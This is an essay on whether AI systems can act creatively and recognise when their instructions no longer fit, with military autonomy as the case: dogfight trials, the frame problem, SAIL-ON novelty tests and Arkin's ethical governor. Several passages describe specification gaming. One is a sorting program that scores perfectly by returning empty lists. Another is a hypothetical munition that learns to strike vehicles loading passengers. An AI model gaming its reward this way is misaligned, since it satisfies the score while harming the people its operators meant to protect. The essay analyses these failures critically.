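After four defeats, Banger said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). In the last fight, he turned sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft had been circling and took the fight down towards the minimum permitted altitude. This was a shrewd choice because Heron's programs had gone below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had since trained Falco to avoid the mistake. Banger survived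 much longer but still lost, and he did not fire a shot in any of the five fights.

Banger had changed his approach within minutes, after four losses. The rules did not let the programs learn during the event, so Falco responded to his new tactic with what it had learned beforehand. That was enough because its developers had foreseen the danger near the ground. The fight shows that a machine can be prepared for an opponent's change of tactics, but Falco did not devise a new response during the fight.

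### Real aircraft in 2026

The contest's most obvious limitation was that nobody flew a real aircraft. By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Much of the early flying used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 rebuilt as a one-off test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human pilot aboard who could take back control with a switch.

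AI agents have also begun to fly without perfect information. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes tests in April 2026 in which AI agents flying the X-62A made 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from a real infrared sensor. Sensor data can be late, noisy or missing, so this is a better test than a simulator that supplies exact positions.

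Developers are now moving on to harder kinds of combat. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time on 26 October 2026. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes AI agents that trained in simulation and are now flying the Swedish Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. At those distances pilots fight with missiles and sensors, so working out what the other side is doing matters more than precise aim.

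Uncrewed American jets have also fired real missiles. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the first launch of an air-to-air missile in July, and *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) covers live-fire tests of another model, the YFQ-42, in December. These launches prove that the aircraft can carry and fire missiles, but not that software made the decision to fire, since a person can give that order remotely.

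These flights are better evidence of skill than of invention, because an intercept is a standard manoeuvre and a machine can fly one well without finding anything new. They do show that learned flying can work outside a simulator, which removes one easy objection to the AlphaDogfight result. DARPA's programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of real war.

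### Payne's calculating machines

Kenneth Payne, whose rules for warbots call for machines to work creatively, has doubted that they can. In his 2016 post *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, he argued that AlphaGo's apparent intuition was an illusion. Creative people reflect consciously on what their ideas mean, he wrote, while AlphaGo weighed probabilities. He thought Go suited this approach because it has an enormous number of positions but very few types of move. War is more varied, so he expected AI to matter first in narrow tactical jobs such as flying, a forecast that has held up well.

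Payne's description of AlphaGo has held up less well. He wrote that its favoured moves were "those that had succeeded before", but the position at move 37 had almost certainly never occurred. AlphaGo had to apply what it had learned from other positions, so the calculation Payne was describing can still produce something new.

Payne returned to the subject in *I, Warbot* (2021), this time using Boden's three kinds of creativity. In Salisbury's account of the book, machines are excellent at exploring a set of possibilities, only appear to combine ideas, and cannot transform the set. She concludes that armies should use AI for tactics and leave strategy to people.

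Salisbury attributes the success of game programs to "brute force", meaning that they probe every possible outcome. This is impossible in Go, which has far more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. AlphaGo had to select the few moves worth examining, as Payne explained in 2016. Such selection is also a large part of how people explore a problem well.

### Multiplying matrices in fewer steps

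Mathematics offers a harder test of Payne's view than games do, because researchers can work on an open problem for decades without knowing the answer. One such problem concerned multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers multiply them constantly in graphics, physics and AI.

The method taught in schools multiplies two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns in about *n*³ steps. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting a large table into four blocks, and each block into four more, repeats the saving at every level and reduces the number of steps to about *n*^2.81. Two four-by-four tables take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications this way, compared with 64 by the school method.

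In 2025 a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

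The new method fits Payne's idea of exploration, since it is a better option in a very large set of possible methods. But people had been free to search the same set since 1969 without finding it, so exploration alone can find methods that experts have missed for decades.

Payne could still reply that people posed the question and the rules of algebra stayed the same, so the machine explored possible multiplication methods but did not transform mathematics. That reply makes his claim hard to test. If any answer to a question people have already asked counts as exploration, no solution to a known problem, however original, could be evidence against his claim. By the same standard, most human mathematicians do not transform mathematics either.

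### The case that agents still do not transform

More recently, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend Payne's distinction in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, which is about agents built on language models. They separate the creativity of a product from that of the process behind it. They accept that agents already make new, surprising and valuable things by combining and exploring, but deny that agents have reached transformation.

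Their argument begins with how an agent chooses an action. A language model predicts what text is likely to come next, and a surrounding program carries out any commands in that text. The model learned its predictions mostly from human writing. They argue that letting the agent make its own tools does not help, because the same model writes the tools. In their view, the agent can go somewhat beyond the examples it has seen, but it cannot drop or change an assumption that defines a field.

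The fact that a model learned from people does not show that an agent built on it cannot go beyond them. The agent can generate many unlikely continuations, test them and keep what works, instead of accepting the most likely one. Training can also reward correct answers over common ones. AlphaGo had also learned from human games, and it played a move to which its own model of human play gave a very low probability.

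Franceschelli and Musolesi write that language models can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot invent premises from experience. They also discuss a new formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived, which they regard as an extension of known patterns. They would be more impressed by, for example, a new kind of geometry or an unprecedented artistic style. They admit that nobody knows how to test for transformation systematically.

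They find three things missing from the process behind the product. Agents have no interest of their own in a task, do not learn permanently from each experience, and do not act intentionally. The lack of permanent learning matters most for weapons. An agent can keep notes on what happened and read them later, but the underlying model usually stays the same. A munition built this way could learn during one mission that villagers use armoured vehicles as ambulances, then start the next without knowing it unless someone passed the notes on.

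They do not think engineers should try to close every gap. Like Roli and colleagues, they warn that a machine with its own interests might escape human control.

Most battlefield problems also don't require transformation. The low pass over the villagers' vehicle combines a familiar manoeuvre with an unusual purpose, and Dodge's escape fire used a fact that every firefighter knew. If machines can combine and explore but never transform, they could still find responses as good as these.

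### When new ideas do not help

To learn how often an agent's new ideas are good, researchers need to count its failures too, because a famous success may be one of a thousand attempts. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, using ten contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a task, such as recognising diseased leaves in photographs.

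The researchers gave each agent eight hours and up to ten successful attempts per run. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 and others used Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Following Boden, they measured two kinds of novelty. For the first, they compared each attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts. For the second, they compared it with people's public solutions from the same contest, which numbered between 877 and 3,747 per task.

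For the second measure, a program found the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and GPT-5 then rated how different the agent's approach was, from 0 for routine to 4 for transformational. A model's ratings of other models may be unreliable, and GPT-5 was also rating its own work. The researchers had three people rate 300 attempts for the first kind of novelty, and GPT-5's ratings agreed with theirs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. A comparison with another model's ratings found no sign that GPT-5 favoured its own work. The researchers did not check the second measure against human raters in the same way.

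| Who produced the solutions | Average novelty compared with human solutions (0–4) |
|---|---|
| People with bronze medals | 0.29 |
| People with silver medals | 0.52 |
| People with gold medals | 0.74 |
| Agent using GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different contest | 2.39 |

The GPT-5 agent's work was almost twice as novel as the gold medallists' work, but only 17 of its 80 runs (21.25 per cent) performed well enough for a medal. Human medallists with more novel work tended to win better medals. For the agent, changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in performance.

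The solutions in the last row of the table show why novelty alone is worth little. They were sensible programs for the wrong task, and they scored highest for novelty because nobody in the contest had tried anything like them. The GPT-5 agent's work was closer to what people had done, so it was not just searching at random, but much of what it found was new without being useful.

In one run on the leaf-disease contest, the agent had found an approach unlike anything in the human collection by its fourth attempt. It spent the rest of the run refining that approach, although its accuracy stopped improving. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the agent had no signal that the approach had reached its limit, and no means of going back to look for another. The Mann Gulch crew also held on to their first idea of the fire, though they had minutes to reconsider and the agent had hours.

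The comparison with people is harsh on the agent because the medallists were chosen for having done well, while the agent's average includes all its failures. Kaggle usually gives medals to roughly the top tenth of entrants in large contests, so a medal in one run out of five is a respectable record. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The study mentions OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. The study's lasting lesson is that an army that wants a creative weapon should not take unusual behaviour as a sign of good behaviour.

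### Goals that someone can check

In each of these successes, people set the goal, and someone or something could check whether the machine had reached it. Go has a winner, the simulator kept score, algebra shows whether a multiplication method works, and Kaggle ranks entries by a number. Tim Grayson of DARPA told Aviation Week that the agency picked dogfighting because its limits are clear enough for a program to master it, and that machines were still far from making the intuitive decisions needed to manage a battle. Checking also makes failure useful. Falco could lose millions of simulated fights and improve after each one, and AlphaEvolve could discard any number of bad methods.

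In some military tasks, success is easy to measure. A ship's crew knows within seconds whether a gun has stopped an incoming missile, and engineers can simulate the encounter many times. But no instrument measures whether the civilian harm expected from an attack was excessive, and after a strike on a village, people may never go back to find out who was in the vehicle that was hit. A machine can practise such decisions only against a score that people have made up, and the score may leave out what they care about.

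In another example from Lehman and colleagues' collection, researchers used digital evolution to repair a faulty list-sorting program. Their test checked whether the items in the finished list were in order. The process produced a program that always returned an empty list, which got a perfect score because an empty list has no items out of order.

The same kind of search produced the robot that walked on its elbows. In both cases the search had only found something that scored well, even though the robot's solution delighted the researchers and the empty list was useless. DeMay and colleagues describe a similar risk in training fighter programs. Developers often add small rewards for behaviour that experts consider good, so that a program gets feedback before the end of a fight. These rewards can encourage behaviour that nobody intended.

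Suppose an army trains the munition in simulation, rewarding it for every armoured vehicle it destroys and penalising it for every civilian car it hits. A strike on the villagers' vehicle would earn the full reward. The munition might also learn to wait for vehicles that stop to load passengers, because they are easier to hit. It would then have found a new and effective tactic that made it especially dangerous to ambulances. The designers could penalise attacks on vehicles carrying wounded people, but only if they had thought of that case.

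## Can a machine tell that its instructions no longer fit?

If the designers never thought of an armoured vehicle full of wounded villagers, the munition can spare it only by recognising that its instruction does not fit the situation. It would have to pick out the few relevant facts, such as the stretchers, from everything else its sensors record. AI researchers met this difficulty decades ago in much simpler tasks and call it the frame problem.

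### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett uses a story about three robots to explain the problem. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out to get the battery. R1 has in its memory that the bomb is on the wagon, but it does not infer that the bomb will come out too, and the bomb destroys it.

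The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and it is still working through similar proofs when the bomb goes off. Their last robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of those to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

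R2D1 fails because sorting facts one by one takes as long as thinking about them. A person in the same position would never think of the colour of the walls, and so would not need to dismiss it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* separates a narrow version of the problem from a wide one. The narrow version arose in programs that reason by formal logic. Suppose a program contains two formulas, one for how painting changes an object's colour and one for how moving changes its position. It cannot conclude that a red box is still red after someone moves it, because neither formula rules out a change of colour. Programmers could add a formula for each property that an action doesn't change, but 20 actions and 50 properties would require nearly 1,000 extra formulas. Researchers have more or less solved this by letting programs assume that things stay the same unless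 there is evidence that they changed.

The wide version, which philosophers still disagree about, is about relevance. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would first have to recognise the context, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that this itself requires picking out relevant features.

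Dennett did not think the problem proved that artificial intelligence was impossible. He called it "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", since people somehow make a midnight snack without first reviewing everything they know about bread.

### Weapons that freeze or fire too soon

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, applied Dennett's story to weapons. He was criticizing the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for software that checks each attack against the laws of war. Klincewicz argued that such software can work only after something has determined which facts are relevant to the check. Soldiers "at least know when to stop thinking", he wrote, but without a way to pick out the relevant facts, a weapon that examines every possible consequence will sit idle like R1D1, and one that skips the examination will act rashly like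 R1.

The munition in the armoured-vehicle case resembles R1. Its camera may record the stretchers, but nothing in its software connects them with the decision to strike.

Klincewicz expected that even if engineers solved the problem, their solution would be enormously complex, perhaps with separate search programs for hostage rescues, forest fighting and every other kind of mission. Complex software has more bugs, and attackers can use bugs to take control of a machine. He thought a hijacked weapon would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules, so the attempt to make weapons ethical would defeat itself. As evidence that military systems are vulnerable, he noted that militants in Iraq had intercepted video from American Predator drones.

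The weakest step is the comparison of harms. Klincewicz admits in a note that he only assumes hacked weapons would be worse, and that the claim needs a more rigorous defence. He also considers cutting the weapon off from all outside communication. That would make it hard to hijack, but he thinks it would then suit only stable, predictable places such as open desert or sea. The weapon would also have to make decisions without its operator's help, because a radio link for requesting that help would give an attacker a way in.

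Learned systems have made part of this argument outdated. Klincewicz set machine learning aside and, in 2015, described sophisticated programs based on networks as a promise, which was fair at the time. Language models can now pick out relevant facts without a separate search program for each kind of task. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked 13 models to act as a city guide. Each received ten facts, including a building that might collapse, children playing in a square and mimosa in bloom, and had to decide which ones affected the route to the library. Then the path beside an old café closed and the visitor wanted to go on by train, so the café and the train delays became relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five attempts, while the results of the small open models varied.

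This was a single easy task, and someone had already described the city in ten sentences. A munition receives no such description, so the system must first identify a patch of pixels as "people on stretchers". Klincewicz treated this step as a separate difficulty and called it the representation problem.

Language models have also made R1's kind of mistake. *ProRAC* (2025) found that their errors in reasoning about actions still followed old patterns, such as overlooking indirect effects, though the models it tested are now far behind the best. Paralysis is much less of a worry than it was in 1984, because a language model does not have to work through irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls, before it answers. Rashness is still a danger, especially in a system that works quickly and reports great confidence.

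The security risk that worried Klincewicz has also changed. An attacker may not need to break into a learned system, because people can mislead it through its visual input. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) notes that researchers had already done this to programs that read street signs and recognise faces.

### When a confident machine is wrong

A learned system picks out whatever was relevant in its training. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those it was trained on. For instance, a program trained on photographs of intact vehicles on summer roads may be used where vehicles are burnt out and half covered in snow.

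A typical image classifier gives a score to each label it has learned, and the scores add up to 100 per cent. It has no label for "something else", so it gives a new kind of object one of the old labels, sometimes with a high score. Engineers can test whether answers scored at 99.9 per cent are right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the result holds only for cases like the ones they tested.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) became a well-known demonstration of this weakness. The study turned familiar objects around in three dimensions and used the classifier's internal numbers to search for poses that it would get wrong, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The essay in *Technology and Society*, by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, reproduces some of the results for a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, and points out that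 a bus on its side is rare on an ordinary road but normal on a battlefield.

The researchers searched for failures, so their study shows that such failures existed but not how often a randomly chosen bus would cause one. Its classifiers are also very old by 2026 standards. The essay's more lasting point is that engineers could not predict when a misidentification would happen.

An invented example shows why this matters for the choice between striking and asking. Suppose that a wrong strike costs 1,000 and that asking a human costs 5, in whatever units the army uses to compare harms. Let *p* be the probability that a strike would be right. The expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) × 1,000, so the weapon should strike only if

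(1 − *p*) × 1,000 < 5, which means *p* > 0.995.

The weapon should therefore strike only if its confidence is above 99.5 per cent. In an unfamiliar situation, it calculates a confidence of 99.9 per cent and an expected loss of 1, so it strikes. But the true probability that it is right is 60 per cent, which makes the expected loss 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, or 80 times the loss from asking. The weapon applied a sensible rule correctly, but its confidence estimate was wrong.

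Suppose the weapon encounters 1,000 vehicles. Its figure of 99.9 per cent is accurate for the 990 ordinary ones, but the true figure for the 10 strange ones is 60 per cent.

| What the weapon does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Asks about every vehicle | 5,000 |
| Strikes every vehicle, as its stated confidence allows | 4,990 |
| Strikes the 990 ordinary vehicles and asks about the 10 strange ones | 1,040 |

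Recognising which cases are strange reduces the total penalty by almost four-fifths. The example assumes that the human always answers correctly and that the thousandth question is no more burdensome than the first, though operators do tire. The weapon that strikes every vehicle is right 99.501 per cent of the time on average. An acceptance test based only on that average would therefore narrowly pass it, although four of its five expected errors come from one per cent of the cases.

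A classifier could report 99.9 per cent confidence that the villagers' vehicle is an armoured vehicle and be correct. But the commander needs the probability that striking it is right, which the classifier was not built to estimate, so even perfectly accurate confidence scores might not make the villagers any safer.

### Changing the rules of Monopoly

From 2019 to 2023 DARPA ran SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a research programme on how machines cope with the unexpected. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page gives examples of unexpected situations, such as an adversary's surprise actions and unfamiliar terrain. At the launch, the programme's manager, Ted Senator, said a machine must recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world (DARPA, 2019).

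The programme counted a situation as novel if it broke a stated or unstated assumption in the picture that an agent (a program that acts in some environment) had of its surroundings (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*). By this definition, a situation can be novel for a program even if its designers expected it. To make sure the designers had not expected it either, DARPA kept the ten teams that built agents apart from the six that tested them (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). This separation makes the programme a better test of unforeseen situations than most, because developers who write their own surprises tend to prepare for them.

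One test environment was the board game Monopoly. Players who own every property of one colour may build houses there and charge higher rents. If the testers gave the most expensive property a colour of its own, its owner could start building at once, and a program that understood the game should take advantage of this. In each trial, an agent played 100 games, and at some point the testers made a change that lasted for the remaining games.

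In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report how their agent performed against three simpler programs. Their agent also outperformed those of the other competing teams on most measures at that stage.

| Change to the game | Trials in which the agent correctly detected the change | Games won |
|---|---|---|
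| None | – | 76% |
| New kinds of object or action (hard) | 48% | 29% |
| New values, such as different rents (medium) | 90% | 94% |
| New arrangement of the board (hard) | 32% | 82% |

The agent did badly when the game contained a new kind of element. On rearranged boards, it won more games than before, even though it failed to detect the change in two out of three trials. Holder and colleagues conclude from results like this that an agent's performance after a change does not depend directly on whether it detects the change. Some agents kept playing well because their method never relied on the part of the game that had changed.

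That kind of robustness is welcome in Monopoly, but in a weapon it could hide the fact that the instructions no longer fit. A munition that scores well by destroying armoured vehicles would keep scoring well while destroying ambulances.

*NovPhy* (2023) tested how well people and programs detect and adapt to change in the video game Angry Birds, in which players launch birds at pigs with a slingshot. In the test, 47 people with little or no experience of the game played levels in which something changed partway through. They detected the change in 96 per cent of trials, usually in the first level where it appeared. The best program tested for detection noticed it in about 45 per cent. Two learning programs eventually did better than people on one kind of change, but they had 40 levels to adapt and the people had four.

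The programs detected changes by monitoring how often they succeeded. This works if the change makes them fail, such as a stronger gust of air that blows a bird off course. It would not work for the munition, which would hit the villagers' vehicle and record a success. People would not necessarily do better. The changes they missed most often included an upward push of air that was invisible until a bird flew through it. An operator would have the same difficulty if all the wounded were inside the vehicle with the hatches shut.

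SAIL-ON also had a military test environment. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store defended by missiles. When the missiles' range increases, the agent does not recognise the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles shoot down.

The scoring gave a full point for destroying the ammunition store, half a point for calling off the mission and nothing for failure. Rewarding an agent for stopping is a good idea that weapons designers could copy. But Chadwick and colleagues deliberately kept the agent's goal fixed, because changing it would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. They list a civilian town near the target among the possible surprises, as something that makes the mission harder. The agent therefore had to find out whether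 its plan still worked, but never had to consider whether the store was still worth destroying. SAIL-ON is good evidence about how machines of that period handled changed facts, but it hardly tested whether they could recognise a goal that no longer made sense.

An agent that reported a change in every game would never miss one, so SAIL-ON also counted false alarms, as Holder and colleagues explain. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, suppose that the weapon recognises all 10 strange ones but also mistakes 99 of the 990 ordinary ones for strange. It asks 109 questions and strikes 891 vehicles, at an expected cost of 545 + 891 = 1,436. That is more than 1,040 but far below 4,990, so a commander could accept many false alarms to catch the few cases that matter.

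The agents in SAIL-ON predate the current generation of language models, so their results do not show the limits of today's machines. Holder and colleagues expected language models to help machines reason about new situations and explain them, and recommended combining them with systems that adapt to live sensor data. A munition with general knowledge of what stretchers are for could at least connect them with a reason not to strike. But even good reasoning about ambulances would not stop it from striking one if it mistook the stretchers for rifles.

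### Told that it was a simulation

A machine can also receive the right evidence but give it too little weight. Suppose engineers tell an AI system that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to real equipment. The system sees signs that its surroundings are real, discounts them because of what the engineers said, and carries on with its task.

This failure would differ from a classifier's mistake about a bus on its side, because the system would have the information it needed. The captain of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake after tentatively deciding that an airliner was hostile. Petrov, by contrast, gave enough weight to the details that did not fit.

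Military orders also contain statements about the world, such as that an area holds only enemy vehicles, and a weapon would have to determine how far to rely on them. If it always accepted them, it would attack the area even if villagers were there, but if it rejected them too easily, an enemy could trick it into calling off a lawful attack.

As with exceptions to a rule, an army could let a system call off an attack when its instructions no longer seem to fit, but never start a new one for that reason. In the invented simulation, if the system stopped when the evidence looked wrong, the only harm to its engineers would be an unfinished test.

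### Rules for a confused machine

Some engineers have tried to prepare machines for surprises without predicting them. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that no designer can foresee everything, because people will invent new things after a machine enters service and familiar events can combine in unfamiliar ways. They propose broad rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers would separately define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a particular machine. A car could reduce its speed, and a loitering munition could climb and circle.

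These rules are useful only if the machine has some sign that it is confused, and the villagers' vehicle gives the munition none.

Another of their suggestions might help more. A delivery robot whose path is blocked could gently push the obstacle to find out whether it is an empty box. A low pass over the villagers' vehicle would be a similar probe, because the people on board might react differently from soldiers. An army could require a probe or a second look before every strike that allows time for one. The munition would not first have to recognise that this vehicle was unusual, and its designers would only have to foresee that some vehicles would not be what they seemed. The munition would still have to interpret the reaction correctly, and survive the pass if the crew were hostile.

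Marron and colleagues also observe that a machine may not detect that it needs help, so other people should be able to offer it. A passer-by should be able to warn a self-driving car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to take over. The villagers know better than anyone what their vehicle is for, and they could use that knowledge to warn off a munition that responded to a waved sheet, but enemy crews would soon copy the signal. An operator's intervention is harder to imitate, but it requires a radio link, which jamming can block and which Klincewicz feared a hacker could use.

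## Can the laws of war be turned into a program?

If a link to an operator may fail, designers could try to build the law into the munition itself. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose proposal Klincewicz criticised, has made one of the most detailed attempts. With US Army funding, his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote a program that checks every lethal action a robot is about to take and blocks the unlawful ones. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

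### How the governor works

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It cannot pick a target. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns data from sensors, mission orders and outside intelligence into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares them with a stored list of constraints.

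Each constraint is a logical formula labeled with its source. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, becomes "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". If both parts are true, the governor forbids the attack. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

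The robot may fire only if the proposed attack passes five checks:

1. People have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot's confidence that it has identified the target is above a threshold set before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one rule requires an attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected collateral damage within the limit for that target.

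If an attack fails a check, the governor blocks it and reports the responsible constraint to the robot's planning software. The fourth check makes holding fire the default, so the robot does not attack merely because nothing forbids it. But under this check the robot also attacks whenever a rule requires an attack and nothing forbids it, so it lacks the freedom to decline that Shany and Shereshevsky value.

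The fifth check is the governor's version of proportionality. Someone rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5, and the governor looks up how much collateral damage that rating allows.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his co-authors call these values purely hypothetical. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, and here almost all of that judgement is in the rating and the table. At level 5 the table rules nothing out. The governor can only enforce a proportionality judgement that people have already made.

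The laboratory demonstrated the program on a simulated armed drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside the permitted area, but the cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched the available weapons and release points until it found a way to bomb the convoy and spare both buildings. It then allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

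In both scenarios, the governor had the facts it needed. The 2009 report calls it "a major assumption" that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle.

### The villagers' vehicle and the five checks

Suppose the munition in the armoured-vehicle case carries a governor, which would handle some of the awkward situations well. If the munition found a crew waving a white sheet and its sensors recognised the gesture, the governor would treat the crew as non-combatants and signal friendly forces to take them prisoner. If it found the farmer's tractor with steel plates welded on, its confidence would probably fall below the threshold. Arkin's design allows the robot to manoeuvre for a better look in such cases, perhaps with a low pass.

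The villagers' vehicle meets every condition for an attack. The commander has authorised force and accepted responsibility. The shape and engine heat match the profile, so confidence is high. No hospital or monument is nearby, and the rules of engagement require attacks on enemy armour. The governor estimates collateral damage by counting the civilians around the target, and it counts none because it classifies anyone on board as crew. The munition fires, and the record contains no violation.

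The designers could add a constraint against attacking any vehicle that carries wounded civilians, and software to recognise stretchers, but again only if they had thought of the case first.

Arkin's wider design, whose parts Briggs (2010) lists in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, also includes an ethical adapter, which restricts a robot's use of weapons after it has caused more harm than predicted. This could limit the damage from a mistake that nobody foresaw, if the robot survived its attack and identified whom it had killed. A loitering munition can't meet these conditions because it is destroyed when it explodes on its target.

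### Better than soldiers

In his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin argues for robots that follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he has never claimed that the governor would be perfect. He had told *The New York Times* the year before that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". Schieman recounts that Arkin relied partly on a US Army survey of soldiers who had served in Iraq, which found a disturbing tolerance for torture and for the abuse of civilians. Robots would feel no anger or fear, and designers could make them more cautious than a soldier who has to protect his own life.

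The standard itself is hard to reject, since a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do would save lives even if it made mistakes. But soldiers differ from one another, and one of them might notice the bandages. Munitions with the same governor all have the same gaps, so every one of them would strike the villagers' vehicle and repeat the mistake in similar situations elsewhere.

The robot could also be compared with a soldier who has a governor, because the governor only blocks attacks and an army could fit it to weapons that people fire. Suppose soldiers wrongly decide to attack in 10 of every 100 cases where they should hold back, and the governor misses 10 of every 100 unlawful attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, a soldier with a governor makes one wrongful attack in 100 such cases, while either alone makes ten. The pair would also hold back from more lawful attacks,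 and a soldier might grow careless if he relied on the governor. Even so, a good governor is as much a reason to assist soldiers as to replace them.

In 2016, the Canadian philosopher Duncan MacIntosh went further than Arkin, arguing that the values behind the rule of law favour automating its enforcement as far as possible, including in war. People want laws to be general, known in advance and applied to everyone alike, but officials fall short because they are biased, tired or afraid. A machine could apply a rule the same way every time. MacIntosh also denied that such delegation would be strange, because governments already leave these decisions to soldiers, police officers and judges whom they do not directly control. His argument applies only to machines that are competent in the law.

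Consistency is valuable if the rule is right, but a consistent machine also repeats the mistakes of a bad rule. Ordinary legal systems deal with this by allowing appeals. For example, a driver can contest a speed camera fine, and a court can then apply equity in Aristotle's sense, but nobody can appeal against a missile strike. MacIntosh's argument is therefore much stronger for automatic prohibitions than for automatic attacks, since a commander who disagrees with a machine's refusal to fire can usually still order the attack by other means.

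### Rules that are open on purpose

Lucy Suchman's objection to programs like Arkin's grew out of her research at Xerox in the early 1980s, when she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a help system that inferred what they were doing from a built-in plan. The copier could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It could not detect what the users said to each other, so when they misunderstood a step, it often kept giving instructions that made no sense to them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that a plan helps people to act but does not determine what they do. For example, canoeists may plan their route through rapids from the bank, but once they are in the water they respond to the current.

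Thirty years later, Suchman (2016) applied the same idea to weapons in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. She writes that orders have a "strategic vagueness" because nobody can know the exact conditions of combat in advance. Those who write military rules therefore leave them open and rely on trained people to judge how they apply. She considers this openness a strength because it lets a general rule work in particular situations. The law is open in the same way. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and no programmer could turn that into a recognition test. Yet designers must specify exactly when a machine should act. Suchman concludes that weapons that select human targets on their own cannot comply with the law, and that states should prohibit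 them.

The governor supports part of this. It could include proportionality only because people had already replaced the open legal test with a rating and a table.

Suchman also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American plan for a missile shield in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished whether a program does what its specification says from whether the specification suits the situation the program is in. Simulated tests can establish the first, but only long experience in realistic conditions can give much confidence about the second. In the case of the villagers' vehicle, the governor does exactly what its specification says.

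Suchman thought that nobody could build up this kind of experience with deadly weapons. The war in Ukraine has weakened that claim, because engineers there revise drones within weeks in response to reports from the front. But those reports mostly concern whether a drone reached and hit its target, and are much less likely to establish who was inside it.

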